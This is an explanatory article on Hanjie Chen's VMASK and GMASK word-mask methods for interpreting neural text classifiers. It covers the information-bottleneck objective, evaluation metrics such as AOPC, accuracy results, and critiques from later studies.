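# Hanjie Chen's word-mask methods for explaining text classifiers and sentence-pair models

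## What word masks are and how explanations are tested

Researchers use word masks to find out which words a neural text model relies on. A neural network receives each word of a text as a list of numbers, and a word mask multiplies that list by either 1, which keeps the word, or 0, which blanks it out. Hanjie Chen, a computer scientist at Rice University in Houston, has published two methods that learn these masks instead of setting them by hand. Chen and Ji (2020), in *Learning Variational Word Masks to Improve the Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, introduced VMASK (variational word masks), which trains the masks together with a text classifier to make the classifier easier to explain. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Network Predictions on Sentence Pairs via Learning Word-Group Masks*, introduced GMASK (group masks), which explains a trained model's prediction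 about a pair of sentences by masking groups of words drawn from both, without changing the model.

Chen received her PhD from the University of Virginia in 2023 under Yangfeng Ji, who co-wrote both papers, and has been an assistant professor at Rice since July 2024. She and Ji wrote the GMASK paper with five researchers at IBM Research, where she was an intern in the summer of 2020. Chen describes her current research as explaining, evaluating and controlling large language models. She aims to make AI systems controllable for their developers and accessible to general users.

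### From words to a prediction

A text classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive or negative for a film review. The network first looks up each word's *word embedding*, a list of tens or hundreds of numbers that it stores for every word in its vocabulary. Later layers combine the embeddings, and the last layer turns the result into a probability for each class.

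In *Learning to Explain* (2018), Jianbo Chen (not Hanjie Chen), Song and colleagues built a small network for film reviews that illustrates the stages. They cut or padded every review to 400 words and gave each word an embedding of 50 numbers, so the network's input is a grid of 20,000 numbers. A convolutional layer slides 250 filters along the text, and each filter computes one number from every three neighbouring words. The next layer keeps only the largest number from each filter. A further layer of 250 units combines those numbers, and the network then outputs the probability that the review is positive. It labelled 90% of the test reviews correctly, but its output doesn't show which of the 400 words led to its prediction.

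A mask layer sits between the lookup and everything that follows it. Where $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the embedding of the word at position $t$, the mask layer passes on

$$Z_t = R_{x_t} \cdot \mathbf{x}_t, \qquad R_{x_t} \in \{0, 1\}.$$

If a word's embedding were (0.2, −0.7, 0.4), a mask of 1 would leave it unchanged and a mask of 0 would turn it into (0, 0, 0). With a mask of 0, the word keeps its place in the text, but the model receives none of the information in its embedding.

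A six-word sentence has 64 possible mask settings, and a 200-word review has too many to try. Both of Chen's methods therefore learn the probability that each word's mask is 1 and use it as the word's importance. VMASK ties the mask to the word itself, not its position, so "clever" has the same probability in every text, called its *global importance*. GMASK learns probabilities that apply to only one sentence pair.

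Learned masks were in use before 2020. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola, 2016) and *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Jasmijn Bastings, Wilker Aziz and Ivan Titov, 2019) used them to build classifiers that select the words they base their predictions on. Both methods keep the selection short by penalizing the number of selected words. VMASK has no such penalty, and its training objective balances correct predictions against the amount of information the masks let through.

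### Faithful and plausible explanations

The VMASK paper's examples include the film review "An exceedingly clever piece of cinema". Suppose a classifier correctly labels it positive and somebody wants to know why.

One approach is to probe a trained classifier without changing it. For example, if deleting "clever" lowers the probability of "positive", we can conclude that "clever" mattered. This is called a *post-hoc explanation*, and the score it gives each word is an *attribution*. GMASK takes this approach. VMASK instead changes how the classifier is trained, so that anyone who probes it later finds that its predictions depend on a few informative words.

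Suppose the explanation highlights "clever". Most readers would accept that, but their agreement shows only that they would have picked the same word. The classifier may have learned something else, for instance that reviewers who write "cinema" rather than "movie" tend to like the film. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on distinguishing plausible explanations from faithful ones. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces people, and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction.

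Either quality can occur without the other, and *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) gives an extreme example of each case. A printout of all the model's internal numbers would be perfectly faithful but meaningless to any reader. If people were asked which words they would rely on, and their answer was presented as the explanation, it would be perfectly plausible but unrelated to the model.

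An explanation can help people make better decisions without being even partly faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because they would trust the nicer-looking highlights, but the highlights would reflect nothing of how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation, because people who could judge its faithfulness would not need the explanation. They also rule out tests that depend on the correct labels, since a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes do.

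In the VMASK paper, Chen and Ji treat interpretability as a property of the model and hypothesise that two networks of similar design can differ in it even when they predict about equally well. They first compare two classifiers, A and B, which both label the "cinema" review correctly. LIME, a standard post-hoc method, picks out the three most important words for each. Chen and Ji call model B's explanation easier to understand because its three words include "clever". They repeat the comparison with a negative review, "It becomes gimmicky instead of compelling", and another post-hoc method, and again find that the sentiment word, "gimmicky", stands out for model B.

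Two sentences can illustrate a hypothesis but hardly test it, and "easier to understand" is a judgment about plausibility. Lyu and colleagues point out that when an explanation highlights odd words, either the model relies on those words or the explanation is wrong about the model. If model A does rely on filler words, its strange highlights are accurate and useful, and training that reduces this reliance is a real improvement. If LIME simply works badly on model A, the comparison reveals little about what either model does. Nobody can tell which is true by looking at the highlights. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly argue that when designers call their models "inherently interpretable", the description is only a claim until somebody tests it with the same tests that apply to post-hoc methods.

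### The other methods in the comparisons

Four existing explanation methods recur in Chen's experiments.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to explain individual predictions of any classifier. LIME removes random words from the text, records the model's probability for each altered copy, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. A word's coefficient in the formula is its attribution.

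Chen and Ji use the name SampleShapley for a method from Štrumbelj and Kononenko's *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (2010). It treats the words as players in a cooperative game whose outcome is the prediction, and scores each word by its average contribution when added to the possible sets of other words. The number of sets grows exponentially with the length of the text, so the method estimates the average from a random sample.

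Jianbo Chen and colleagues' L2X trains a second network to pick the few words in each text that carry the most information about the model's output. Once trained, this network explains a new text in a single pass, while LIME must run the original model thousands of times.

IBA (information bottleneck attribution) comes from image recognition. In *Restricting the Flow* (2020), Schulz, Sixt and colleagues replace as much of the signal inside a trained network with noise as they can without losing the classification. They then measure, in bits, how much information each region of the image still supplies. A region that scores zero is not necessary for the prediction.

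The two papers use these methods differently. In the VMASK experiments, Chen and Ji use LIME and SampleShapley as measuring tools, applying them to both the VMASK classifier and the *base model*, which is the same classifier trained without masks. They compare VMASK against versions of L2X and IBA that they rebuilt as layers trained along with the classifier.

| Method | Part in the VMASK experiments | Part in the GMASK experiments |
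|---|---|---|
| LIME | Explains base and VMASK models alike | Competitor |
| SampleShapley | Explains base and VMASK models alike | None |
| L2X | Competitor, rebuilt as a layer trained with the classifier | Competitor, explaining a finished model |
| IBA | Competitor, rebuilt as a layer trained with the classifier | Competitor, explaining a finished model |

### Testing whether the chosen words matter

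If an explanation ranks words by importance, an experimenter can check the ranking by taking words away and running the model again. The *area over the perturbation curve*, or AOPC, tests whether the top-ranked words were needed. The experimenter removes the top word, then the top two, and so on up to $U$ words, and each time notes how far the probability of the predicted class has fallen from its starting value. Hanjie Chen and colleagues define the score in the GMASK paper as

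$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{U+1} \left\langle \sum_{u=1}^{U} \big[\, p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x_{\setminus 1 \ldots u}) \,\big] \right\rangle_x .$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the predicted class $y$ given the whole text $x$, and $x_{\setminus 1 \ldots u}$ is the text without its top $u$ words. The angle brackets stand for an average over all test texts. A higher score is better.

Take a review that a classifier labels positive with a probability of 0.95. As the three top-ranked words go, one after another, the probability falls to 0.60, then 0.40, then 0.35. The drops from the starting value are 0.35, 0.55 and 0.60, which sum to 1.50. Dividing by $U + 1 = 4$ gives an AOPC of 0.375. (The extra 1 counts the starting point of the curve, where no word has gone and the drop is zero.)

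The order of the words affects the score, because AOPC is higher when the most decisive words come first. If the explanation had listed the same three words in an order that lowered the probability to 0.90, then 0.80, and finally 0.35, the drops would sum to only 0.80 and the score would be 0.20.

AOPC figures from the two papers are not comparable. The GMASK paper removes up to ten words and reports fractions, while the VMASK paper removes five and reports percentages. The VMASK paper also describes AOPC in words, as the average change in the predicted class's probability on deleting the top $n$ words. That could also describe the final drop alone, which in the worked example is 0.60, whereas the AOPC is 0.375.

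*Post-hoc accuracy*, which Jianbo Chen and colleagues introduced along with L2X, reverses the procedure. The experimenter keeps only the top $k$ words, blanks out the rest, and checks whether the model makes the same prediction as before. Over $M$ texts,

$$\text{post-hoc-acc}(k) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\big[\, y_m(k) = y_m \,\big],$$

where $y_m$ is the model's label for the whole of text $m$ and $y_m(k)$ is its label for the top $k$ words alone. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 when the two labels agree and 0 when they differ. On film reviews that averaged 231 words, ten words chosen by L2X were enough to reproduce the model's prediction more than 90% of the time.

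Post-hoc accuracy has to be compared with a baseline. If a model predicts two classes equally often, and it gives every stripped text the same label, that label will match the original prediction half the time. With six equally common classes, it will match one time in six. A post-hoc accuracy of 60% is therefore poor for two classes and fairly good for six.

Both measures follow Jacovi and Goldberg's rules because they compare the model only with itself, without using correct labels or human judgments of the words. Jianbo Chen and colleagues also ran a different kind of test, in which crowd workers saw the ten chosen words and guessed the review's sentiment. Their guesses matched the model's prediction for 84.4% of reviews. This shows that people can make sense of the words, but it is evidence about plausibility.

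AOPC tests whether the chosen words were needed, and post-hoc accuracy tests whether they are enough on their own. The two measures can give different results for the same word. In "a clever, brilliant film", either adjective may be enough for a positive label, so "clever" alone does well on post-hoc accuracy. But removing "clever" lowers the probability of that label only slightly, because "brilliant" remains, so "clever" scores low on AOPC. In "not a good film", the word "not" is needed for a negative label but may not produce one alone.

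A model may also react to the broken sentence rather than the missing word, which is a particular problem for AOPC. Jacovi and Goldberg note that explanations that score words one by one, and the deletion tests built on them, assume that each part of the input contributes independently. This assumption fails for the two adjectives in "a clever, brilliant film", for example.

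## How VMASK trains a classifier with word masks

VMASK adds only the mask layer to an ordinary text classifier. This layer multiplies a text's embeddings $\mathbf{x}$ by their masks $R$ to give the masked text, $Z = R \odot \mathbf{x}$. Everything after the layer keeps its original design, so Chen and Ji could add it to three quite different classifiers: a convolutional network, an LSTM (a network that reads a text word by word) and BERT (a much larger network already trained on a great deal of general text).

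Each time a review is used in training, the VMASK layer randomly blanks out some of its words, and the classifier has to predict the label from the rest. Dropout, a standard training technique, can also blank out random words to keep a network from relying too heavily on any one word. But dropout removes every word at the same rate, while VMASK learns a separate rate for each word in the vocabulary.

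### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, asked how to compress a signal into a short code that preserves as much information as possible about a second variable. In one of their examples, the signal is a picture of a face and the second variable is the person's name. In VMASK, the signal is the text, the code is the masked text, and the second variable is the label.

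"Information" has an exact meaning here, which starts from entropy. The *entropy* of an uncertain quantity $Y$ is

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y P(y) \ln P(y),$$

and it is highest when all outcomes are equally likely. A label that is positive or negative with equal probability has an entropy of $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). The *mutual information* $I(Z;Y)$ is the amount by which knowing $Z$ lowers the entropy of $Y$. If the masked text settles the label completely, the mutual information is the full 0.693 nats, and if the masked text has nothing to do with the label, it is zero.

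With $X$ for the original text, Chen and Ji's goal is

$$\max_Z \; I(Z;Y) - \beta \cdot I(Z;X).$$

The first term rewards masked texts that predict the label. The second penalizes all the information that the masked text contains about the original, and the positive number $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. Without the second term, a network could maximize the first by copying the whole input, as Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) point out in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*.

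Nobody can compute this objective directly for real texts. Both terms depend on how often each masked text occurs overall, and calculating that requires summing over every text that could have produced it. For SST-2, one of the film-review datasets in the VMASK experiments, Chen and Ji use a vocabulary of 16,190 words and a length of 50 words per text, so the number of possible texts has more than 200 digits.

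### Two bounds in place of the goal

Alemi and colleagues get around this by replacing each unknown distribution with a known one in a way that makes the direction of the error certain. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero when the two are identical.

For the first term, the unknown is $q(y \mid z)$, the true probability of each label given a masked text. Chen and Ji replace it with $p(y \mid z)$, the classifier's own prediction. Because the KL divergence between the two can't be negative, the replacement can only lower the result:

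$$I(Z;Y) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(y \mid z)\big] + H(Y).$$

The entropy of the labels, $H(Y)$, does not depend on the network, so it drops out of the training objective. The remaining term is the average log-probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label, which ordinary classifiers also maximize.

For the second term, the unknown is $q(z)$, the overall distribution of masked texts. Chen and Ji replace it with a *prior* $p_0(z)$, a distribution that they choose in advance. This time the replacement can only raise the result:

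$$I(Z;X) \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\text{KL}\big[q(z \mid x) \,\|\, p_0(z)\big]\Big].$$

Subtracting a ceiling from a floor gives a floor for the whole objective. For one training text $x$ with label $y$ it is, apart from the constant,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(y \mid z)\big] - \beta \cdot \text{KL}\big[q(z \mid x) \,\|\, p_0(z)\big].$$

Every part of $\mathcal{L}$ is now something that a computer can calculate or estimate, and training pushes it up.

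To make the method practical, Chen and Ji rewrite the penalty in terms of the masks alone, as $\text{KL}[q(R \mid x) \,\|\, p_0(R)]$, because the masked text is the original text times the masks. This changes what the penalty measures. Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, take the same step in a similar method that selects whole sentences. They show that the full penalty has a second term, which grows with the share of the text that gets through, but they treat this term as a constant and drop it. They also warn that the remaining penalty need not remove any information from the text. For example, a mask made entirely of ones does not depend on the text, yet it lets everything through. Whether the penalty discourages such masks depends on the prior.

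### Keep-probabilities and the entropy reward

A second network, with a single layer, generates the masks. It takes a word's embedding and returns the probability $\phi$ that the word's mask is 1. This probability is the word's global importance. The network treats the masks in a text as independent of one another.

The small network and the classifier train together, while the embeddings stay fixed. For the convolutional network and the LSTM, Chen and Ji use ready-made embeddings of 300 numbers per word. For BERT, they first train an ordinary classifier and then load its word embeddings into the VMASK version.

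As the prior, they give every word a probability of 0.5 of being kept, known as a Bernoulli(0.5) distribution. They call this choice non-informative, because it favours neither keeping a word nor blanking it out. It also simplifies the penalty. For a single word,

$$\text{KL}\big[\text{Bernoulli}(\phi) \,\|\, \text{Bernoulli}(0.5)\big] = \ln 2 - h(\phi), \qquad h(\phi) = -\phi \ln \phi - (1-\phi) \ln (1-\phi),$$

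where $h(\phi)$ is the entropy of the word's mask. The constant $\ln 2$ plays no part in training, so subtracting the penalty is the same as adding entropy. Chen and Ji's final objective is therefore

$$\max \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(y \mid R, x)\big] + \beta \cdot H(R \mid x).$$

The entropy of a mask peaks at $\phi = 0.5$ and falls off equally on both sides:

| Keep-probability | Entropy of the mask (nats) | Cost compared with 0.5 |
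|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.6 or 0.4 | 0.673 | 0.020β |
| 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.193β |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.368β |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.637β |

Raising the probability of keeping a word from 0.5 to 0.9 adds a penalty of 0.368β each time the word occurs, which better predictions have to offset. If β is 0.1 and the word is "clever", the average log-probability of the correct label must rise by at least 0.0368, which is roughly a rise from 80% to 83%. Keeping a sentiment word more often can easily produce that gain. Keeping or masking a word such as "the" more often doesn't make the label much easier to predict, so its probability of being kept stays near 0.5. Lowering that probability to 0.1 would add the same penalty as raising it to 0.9, so a move towards zero is worthwhile only for a word that makes the classifier's predictions worse.

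This is quite different from the original bottleneck. A word that the layer always masks passes on none of its embedding, so it should add almost nothing to $I(Z;X)$. Yet the entropy term penalizes it as much as a word that the layer never masks.

Chen and Ji's results fit the arithmetic. In their plot of word frequency against global importance for an LSTM trained with VMASK on Yelp reviews, the ten most frequent words all score around 0.5, while the ten highest-scoring words, all sentiment words, score above 0.8. Some of these sentiment words, such as "funnest" and "craveable", are rare. Across all three classifiers and seven datasets, the correlation between word frequency and importance is close to zero (between −0.079 and 0.028), so VMASK does not simply give common words high scores.

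In *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?*, Chen and Ji (2022) reuse the masks in a later method called FLAT and write that the entropy term will "push the importance scores of most irrelevant words close to 0.5". They expect a few important words to end up near 1 and the remaining unimportant ones near 0. When they trained a model with β set to zero, which removes the entropy term, all its masks stayed close to 1. Training therefore does little to mask words without the entropy term, which separates the words by pulling the uninformative ones down from 1 to about 0.5.

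Ge, Hu and colleagues (2022) interpret the same term differently in *E-VarM*, an extension of VMASK. They use the same prior and derive the same formula, but say its purpose is "to make masks sparse", with more zeros. The term does make masks sparser than ones that are all close to 1, since a probability of 0.5 produces a zero half the time. But it doesn't push toward removing most words, because it raises probabilities that fall below 0.5.

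The penalty needs a lower prior to produce sparse masks, so Paranjape and colleagues restrict theirs to values below 0.5. With a prior of 0.1, the penalty is zero at a keep-probability of 0.1, 0.511β at 0.5 and 1.758β at 0.9, so training favors keeping a sentence only if it improves the prediction enough to offset the penalty. In their experiments on five datasets, the average share of sentences that the model kept was within 0.02 of the prior. When they also let training choose the prior, they put the dropped term back into the objective, which kept the prior low.

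### Learning from random masks

Neural networks learn by using gradients. For each adjustable number, the computer calculates how a slight change would affect the objective, then moves the number slightly in the better direction. Random masks interfere with this because a slight change in a word's keep-probability usually leaves the sampled mask unchanged and occasionally flips it from 0 to 1, and neither result gives a usable gradient.

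Chen and Ji use a workaround called the Gumbel-softmax trick, from Jang, Gu and Poole's *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016). It starts from an exact way of making a random choice. The computer takes the logarithm of each option's probability, adds a random number to each, and picks the option with the larger total. If the random numbers have the form $g = -\ln(-\ln u)$, with $u$ drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the computer picks each option with exactly its original probability. All the randomness then comes from $g$, which does not depend on $\phi$.

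Picking the larger total is still a jump, so the trick replaces it with a smooth formula. For a word mask it gives

$$\tilde{r} = \frac{\exp\big((\ln \phi + g_1)/\tau\big)}{\exp\big((\ln \phi + g_1)/\tau\big) + \exp\big((\ln(1-\phi) + g_0)/\tau\big)},$$

where $g_1$ and $g_0$ are the random numbers for keeping and blanking, and $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature. Take a word with $\phi = 0.8$ and suppose the draws are $g_1 = 0.5$ and $g_0 = 1.0$. The totals are 0.277 for keeping and −0.609 for blanking, so the exact method would return a mask of 1. The smooth formula returns 0.71 at a temperature of 1, 0.85 at 0.5 and 0.9999 at 0.1.

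The masks are therefore fractions during training, and the temperature controls how close they come to 0 or 1. Jang and colleagues explain that lowering the temperature makes the masks more nearly binary but the gradients more erratic. They start with a high temperature and lower it as training goes on. The older alternative, REINFORCE, uses truly binary samples. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola's *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* used it, but Paranjape and colleagues found it quite unstable.

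For each training text, Chen and Ji draw one set of masks, compute the objective and update both networks. They phase in the penalty because, at full strength from the start, it could hold every keep-probability at 0.5 before the classifier learned which words help. This failure is known as posterior collapse.

### From random masks to fixed weights

Once training is over, VMASK stops drawing masks. It multiplies each embedding by the word's keep-probability instead:

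$$Z_t = \phi_{x_t} \cdot \mathbf{x}_t.$$

The same text therefore always gets the same prediction. The formula also implies, although Chen and Ji do not test this, that an "irrelevant" word with a keep-probability of 0.5 has its embedding halved rather than removed. An embedding of (0.2, −0.7, 0.4) becomes (0.1, −0.35, 0.2), which still points in the same direction and still identifies the word. If "the" is multiplied by 0.5 and an important word by 0.9, the important word's multiplier is less than twice as large. The classifier has probably learned not to depend much on "the", because the word was missing about half the time in training, but it can still use the word.

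The small network takes one embedding at a time, which also implies that a word's global importance doesn't depend on its context. "Good" has the same importance in "a good film" and in "not a good film". The classifier may still handle the negation well, since its later layers receive both words, but the score can't show whether it does. Likewise, "not" gets a single score for all its uses, whether it reverses the verdict or appears in "not only".

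Ge and colleagues similarly object that word embeddings hold little information about the particular task. Their masks draw on all of BERT's layers, where each word's representation already reflects the words around it. *Improving Interpretability via Explicit Word Interaction Graph Layer* (2023) describes a layer that updates the embeddings through interactions between words. One version then applies a word mask to the updated embeddings, but it still has only one mask variable per vocabulary word, so context changes the embedding that the mask multiplies but not the word's score.

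### FLAT: similar importance for synonyms

In FLAT (feature-level adversarial training), Chen and Ji use the global scores to defend classifiers against synonym attacks. An attacker replaces a few words of a text with synonyms until the classifier changes its answer. If the masks favour "fantastic" but not "marvelous", for instance, swapping one for the other can flip the prediction. FLAT trains on both original and attacked texts, keeps VMASK's entropy term, and adds a loss

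$$\gamma \sum_{i:\, x_i \neq x'_i} \big|\, \phi_{x_i} - \phi_{x'_i} \,\big|,$$

which grows with the difference in importance between each replaced word $x_i$ and its substitute $x'_i$. The number $\gamma$ sets its weight. Chen and Ji tested an LSTM, a convolutional network, BERT and DeBERTa (a later relative of BERT) on two sets of film reviews, a set of news articles and a set of questions, against two attack programs, Textfooler and PWWS. In all 32 combinations, FLAT classified more attacked texts correctly than ordinary adversarial training, which adds attacked texts but no masks. The margins run from 0.06 to 38 percentage points. Accuracy on unaltered texts stayed roughly the same, and attributions for the original and attacked versions of a text agreed more closely.

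The consistent direction of the results is good evidence that FLAT helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because Chen and Ji ran each setting only once. For the LSTM on SST-2 under Textfooler, accuracy on attacked texts was 17.8% with both the entropy term and the synonym loss, 10.0% without the synonym loss, and 8.4% without either. Without either, the masks have almost no effect and FLAT is nearly the same as ordinary adversarial training, but ordinary adversarial training scored 12.4% in the main comparison. This 4-point difference between nearly equivalent procedures is larger than 15 of FLAT's 32 margins.

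## Whether VMASK makes classifiers more accurate and easier to explain

Chen and Ji claim that VMASK makes classifiers more accurate and helps post-hoc methods explain their predictions better. They tested both claims on seven datasets. IMDB and Yelp contain whole reviews, averaging 268 and 138 words. SST-1 and SST-2 contain single sentences from film reviews, labelled with five grades of sentiment in SST-1 and two in SST-2. The other three are AG News (four news topics), TREC (six types of question) and Subj (subjective and objective sentences).

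### Accuracy in the original tests

The table gives the percentage of test texts that each classifier labelled correctly, first for the base model and then with VMASK.

| Dataset | Convolutional network | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 89.06 → 90.10 | 88.39 → 90.07 | 91.80 → 93.04 |
| SST-1 | 46.32 → 48.92 | 43.84 → 44.12 | 53.43 → 54.53 |
| SST-2 | 85.50 → 85.78 | 83.74 → 84.35 | 92.25 → 92.26 |
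| Yelp | 94.32 → 94.53 | 95.06 → 95.41 | 96.42 → 96.80 |
| AG News | 91.30 → 91.60 | 91.03 → 92.19 | 93.59 → 94.24 |
| TREC | 92.40 → 93.02 | 90.40 → 90.80 | 96.40 → 97.00 |
| Subj | 92.80 → 93.50 | 90.20 → 91.20 | 95.10 → 96.40 |

VMASK beats the base model in all 21 combinations, and it also beats the three other training methods that Chen and Ji tried. Most of the gains are small, with a median of 0.62 percentage points. BERT's gain on SST-2 is 0.01 points, which is less than one of the 1,821 test sentences. That gain may only reflect rounding, because 1,680 correct labels make 92.257%, which is 92.26 when rounded and 92.25 when truncated. On TREC, each gain amounts to two or three of the 500 test questions.

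The convolutional network had the largest gain, classifying about 57 more of the 2,210 SST-1 test sentences correctly with VMASK. But it did slightly worse with VMASK (44.78% against 45.09%) on the validation set, a separate set of texts used to check a model during development. The LSTM gained only 0.28 points on the SST-1 test set but 3.09 on the validation set. A gain of two or three points on this dataset can evidently disappear on different sentences.

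The consistent direction of the results is better evidence than any single margin. VMASK is ahead in 20 of the 21 validation comparisons too, and on IMDB, which has 25,000 test reviews, even the smallest of its three gains means about 260 more reviews classified correctly. But Chen and Ji report only one figure per combination and don't show how much it would vary if they retrained the classifier. They also tuned each model's settings by hand for the best accuracy, and VMASK has extra settings, such as the weight β on the entropy term, which gave them more chances to find a good combination.

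VMASK was compared with three weak alternatives. One is ℓ2-regularization, a standard penalty on large weights. The other two are L2X and IBA, post-hoc methods that Chen and Ji adapted to train along with the classifier. Their version of L2X, which multiplies each word's embedding by a learned score, is less accurate than the base model in all 21 combinations, and on TREC it lowers the LSTM's accuracy from 90.40% to 46.00%. Their version of IBA, which mixes noise into the embeddings, is more accurate than the base model in only six. A comparison with a classifier trained with half of all words masked at random would be more useful, because it would show whether the gains come from learning which words to mask or just from masking.

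### Accuracy in later tests

Ge and colleagues ran Chen and Ji's published code with BERT on ten datasets for their E-VarM paper. VMASK was more accurate than BERT alone on six of them, by 0.28 to 1.23 points, and equal on Yelp. All six are sentiment, topic or subjectivity datasets, where single words are often strong clues. VMASK did worse on the other three:

| Task | BERT alone | VMASK | Masks that use all layers | Full E-VarM |
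|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI: does this sentence answer the question? | 87.07 | 85.03 | 86.00 | 87.94 |
| CoLA: is this sentence grammatical? | 82.45 | 79.41 | 80.19 | 83.99 |
| QQP: do these two questions mean the same? | 90.17 | 86.04 | 87.21 | 91.08 |

Ge and colleagues blame the masks' reliance on word embeddings alone, because a sentence's grammaticality depends on how its words fit together. Their tests of E-VarM with different layers of BERT support this explanation. On CoLA, masks based on the top four layers gave higher accuracy than masks based on the bottom four (82.35% versus 81.36%), while on SST-2 the bottom four did better (91.54% versus 90.87%).

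But this can't be the whole explanation. When Ge and colleagues gave the masks access to all layers and changed nothing else in their method's first stage, the classifier recovered only a quarter to a half of the accuracy that VMASK had lost. It overtook BERT only when they added contrastive learning, a training step that pulls the model's representations of same-class texts together and pushes those of different classes apart. They added it because they think the information bottleneck itself can make the classes overlap, which would be a problem for VMASK however well it selected words.

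Other tests point both ways. Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Interpretation of Neural Text Classification*, trained BERT and an LSTM on IMDB, a set of Yelp reviews by patients, and news articles from the *Guardian*. VMASK improved both classifiers on all three, by 0.10 to 0.94 points. Chen and Ji themselves, with four colleagues, tested VMASK on two relatives of BERT in *Improving Interpretability via Explicit Word Interaction Graph Layer*. With RoBERTa and the smaller DistilBERT on six of the original datasets, VMASK was more accurate than the base model in five cases and less accurate in seven. Its best gain was 0.50 points and its worst loss 3.30. (The same paper also covers the LSTM and BERT, but most of its VMASK figures for them repeat those of 2020.)

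VMASK is ahead in every test on only two of the seven original datasets, IMDB and AG News, and its lead is sometimes as small as 0.01 points. On other datasets, the benefit depends on the task and the classifier, so users can't assume the layer will improve accuracy without testing it on their own data.

### Explanations in the original tests

To test the second claim, Chen and Ji explained both versions of each classifier with LIME and SampleShapley and calculated AOPC, the average fall in the predicted class's probability, over the five top-ranked words. They used every test text for TREC and Subj, and 1,000 random texts for each of the other datasets. VMASK scores higher in 39 of the 42 comparisons, ties in one and scores lower in two, both on TREC. Chen and Ji suggest that because TREC questions average ten words, the top five probably include all the informative ones in either version.

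The largest gain in AOPC is for BERT on SST-2 with LIME, from 35.89 to 46.87, but in half of the comparisons the gain is less than one point. The choice of explanation method can affect AOPC far more than VMASK does. For the BERT base model on Subj, AOPC is 13.08 with LIME and 33.22 with SampleShapley. VMASK raises the LIME score to 17.82, so switching methods would raise this classifier's score more than retraining it.

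Chen and Ji then used post-hoc accuracy to test VMASK's own global importance scores, keeping only the one to ten highest-scoring words in each text. For the convolutional network and the LSTM, two words were enough to reproduce about 80% of predictions, even on IMDB's long reviews. BERT did worse, which Chen and Ji think is probably because it relies more on context.

A base model has no global scores, so the comparison here is with the rebuilt IBA, and VMASK beats it. VMASK may have an unfair advantage because its training already blanks out many words. A two-word text is therefore less unfamiliar to a VMASK classifier than to one trained on noisy versions of every word.

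Chen and Ji also added up LIME's scores over many IMDB reviews to find each classifier's top three words. These are "live", "butcher" and "thrilling" for the BERT base model, and "powerful", "thrilling" and "outstanding" for the VMASK version. In three reviews that Chen and Ji selected, LIME likewise picks sentiment words for the VMASK models and words such as "plot", "of" and "to" for the base models.

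Chen and Ji conclude that such irrelevant words make the base models' predictions unreliable. But the BERT base model labelled 91.80% of IMDB reviews correctly, and LIME could have picked out the irrelevant words by mistake. Chen and Ji also did not run a human study, so "easier to understand" is their own judgement, and the main evidence for better explanations is AOPC.

### Why AOPC can mislead across models

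Researchers first used AOPC to rank explanations and later used it to rank models. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) show in *Robust Infidelity* how ranking models this way can mislead. They took a BERT and a RoBERTa classifier that were about equally good at recognising toxic comments, and masked the most important words of each comment one by one to see when the predicted label changed. RoBERTa's label never changed for 86% of comments, compared with 9% for BERT. RoBERTa therefore received a worse faithfulness score, 11.8 out of 100 against 30.4.

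Yet RoBERTa's behaviour is reasonable, because about 91% of the comments in the dataset are inoffensive, and removing words from an inoffensive comment is very unlikely to make it toxic. Crothers and colleagues conclude that such scores are suitable for comparing explanations of one model, but not for comparing how interpretable different models are.

In *Normalized AOPC* (2024; final version in the ACL 2025 proceedings), Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues make the same objection to AOPC in particular. They name the VMASK paper among eleven studies whose findings the objection may undermine.

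Their simplest example uses two linear models with four inputs, each of which is 0 or 1:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4, \qquad f_2 = 0.0x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4.$$

When all four inputs are 1, both models output 1.0. The exact attribution of each input is its coefficient, so nobody can explain either model better than by listing the coefficients. Removing the inputs in order of importance lowers the outputs as follows:

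| Inputs removed | Total drop in $f_1$ | Total drop in $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average (AOPC) | 0.75 | 0.90 |

(Edin and colleagues divide by the number of steps. The GMASK paper's formula, which divides by one more, gives 0.60 and 0.72.)

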